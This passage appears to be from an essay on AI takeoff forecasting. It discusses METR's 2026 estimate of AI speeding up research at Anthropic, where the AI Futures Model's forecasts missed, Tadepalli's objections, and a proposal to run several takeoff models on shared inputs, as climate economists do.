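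Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

The miss was in a part of the model that the team had recently made more cautious. The largest correction in December 2025 lowered the model's estimate of how much AI helps research before it automates coding. METR's evidence suggests that AI was helping much more than the new model implied. The team was surely right to allow for ideas getting harder to find, but correcting one error can make a forecast worse if another error had been cancelling it out.

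The team's scorecard, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), had also pointed the other way, putting progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later raised to 75%. In August, AI's contribution to research lagged behind the other measures, but by November the team considered that contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Either it grew extraordinarily fast in three months or at least one of the estimates was wrong. Being ahead of the scenario also doesn't mean being ahead of a model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the writing and mostly set out the team's reasoning, because changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work.

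The team then forecast when AI could replace all of a company's human researchers, using several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
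| Use a toy model by Davidson that assumes a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six separate forecasts would be.

The last method, filtering, is an easy way to update a model. The modellers keep its equations and input ranges, run it many times, and discard every run that doesn't match what they have observed. But with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 reached the November speed-up of 1.7, and those that did had unusual inputs. In a typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which makes rapid progress afterwards almost inevitable. If the speed-up has a different cause, the surviving runs match the November figure for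 the wrong reason and forecast progress in 2027 that is too fast. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

Lifland and colleagues looked into why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions. Even so, every author now expects AI to replace human researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

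Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes faster growth in compute for experiments as another cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. According to a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses, experiment compute growing at twice its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. On a log scale, that is about a third of METR's central estimate of 1.9. How much of the speedup comes from extra chips matters for a software intelligence explosion, in which those chips wouldn't be available.

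Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of huge productivity gains, because if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the latest models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff, which Tadepalli converts into a speed-up of about 1.3. This is a better way to ask about productivity, but the figure leaves out any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself, and it comes from OpenAI rather than Anthropic.

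Tadepalli's other main objection is to the framework. METR's report is about AI taking over AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that this will happen soon but doubt the next step, from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything else. The report contains no evidence about that step, so it shouldn't change their minds. Filtering the AI Futures Model's runs provides none either, because every run treats the step the same way.

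### Running several models on the same inputs

All these exercises compare at most two models, and they usually change the inputs and the equations together. Climate economists do better by giving several models the same inputs, so any remaining differences in the results must come from the models themselves.

Kenneth Gillingham, William Nordhaus and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in 2018, using six models of the climate and the economy. They chose three uncertain inputs: population growth, productivity growth, and how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The modelling teams ran their models on the same grid of values. The researchers then used the results to estimate each model's output for any combination of inputs, and drew inputs at random from the same probability distributions for all six. They found that uncertainty about the inputs mattered more than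 the differences between the models.

Nobody seems to have done this for takeoff models, and the climate result may not hold for them. Kwa's rebuild suggests that the equations have little effect on the predicted date when AI automates most research. But adding a minimum cycle time to the standard equation can rule out a tenfold speed-up, whatever the returns to software research, so the equations could greatly affect how fast progress eventually gets.

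A first comparison could start from the moment when AI can do all AI research and use these inputs:

| Shared input | Values |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency just before full automation | 2.5-, 3.5- and tenfold a year |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.8, 1.2 and 2 |
| Elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute | 0.5, 0.83 and 1 |
| Ceiling on software efficiency | 3, 6 and 12 orders of magnitude away |
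| Shortest possible round of improvement | None, one month and three months |

Five inputs with three values each give 243 combinations, or 486 if the teams run each one with both a fixed and a growing stock of chips. Every team would report how much algorithmic efficiency improves after one year and after three, its fastest rate of improvement, and when growth starts to slow. Each model should also have to reproduce the progress of 2024–2026, including the size of AI's contribution. If a model lacks an input, its team should say so instead of substituting something similar. GATE, for example, has no direct link from better AI to more research labour. A list of these gaps would show where the teams disagree about the framework.

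The results would show how much of the disagreement comes from each source. Suppose one model gives a takeoff of one year with a high r and four years with a low r, and a second gives two years and eight years respectively. On a log scale, r accounts for 80% of the variance and the choice of model for 20%. If the second model instead gave four years for either value of r, then r, the choice of model and the interaction between them would each account for a third. Measuring r would then help only people who already trusted the first model.

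The builders should run their own models. Davidson's, Epoch AI's and the AI Futures Project's models all have interactive websites, but Crox found Davidson's unsuited to fine adjustments, and Epoch AI warns that the results of its model, GATE, become unreliable for some ranges of inputs.
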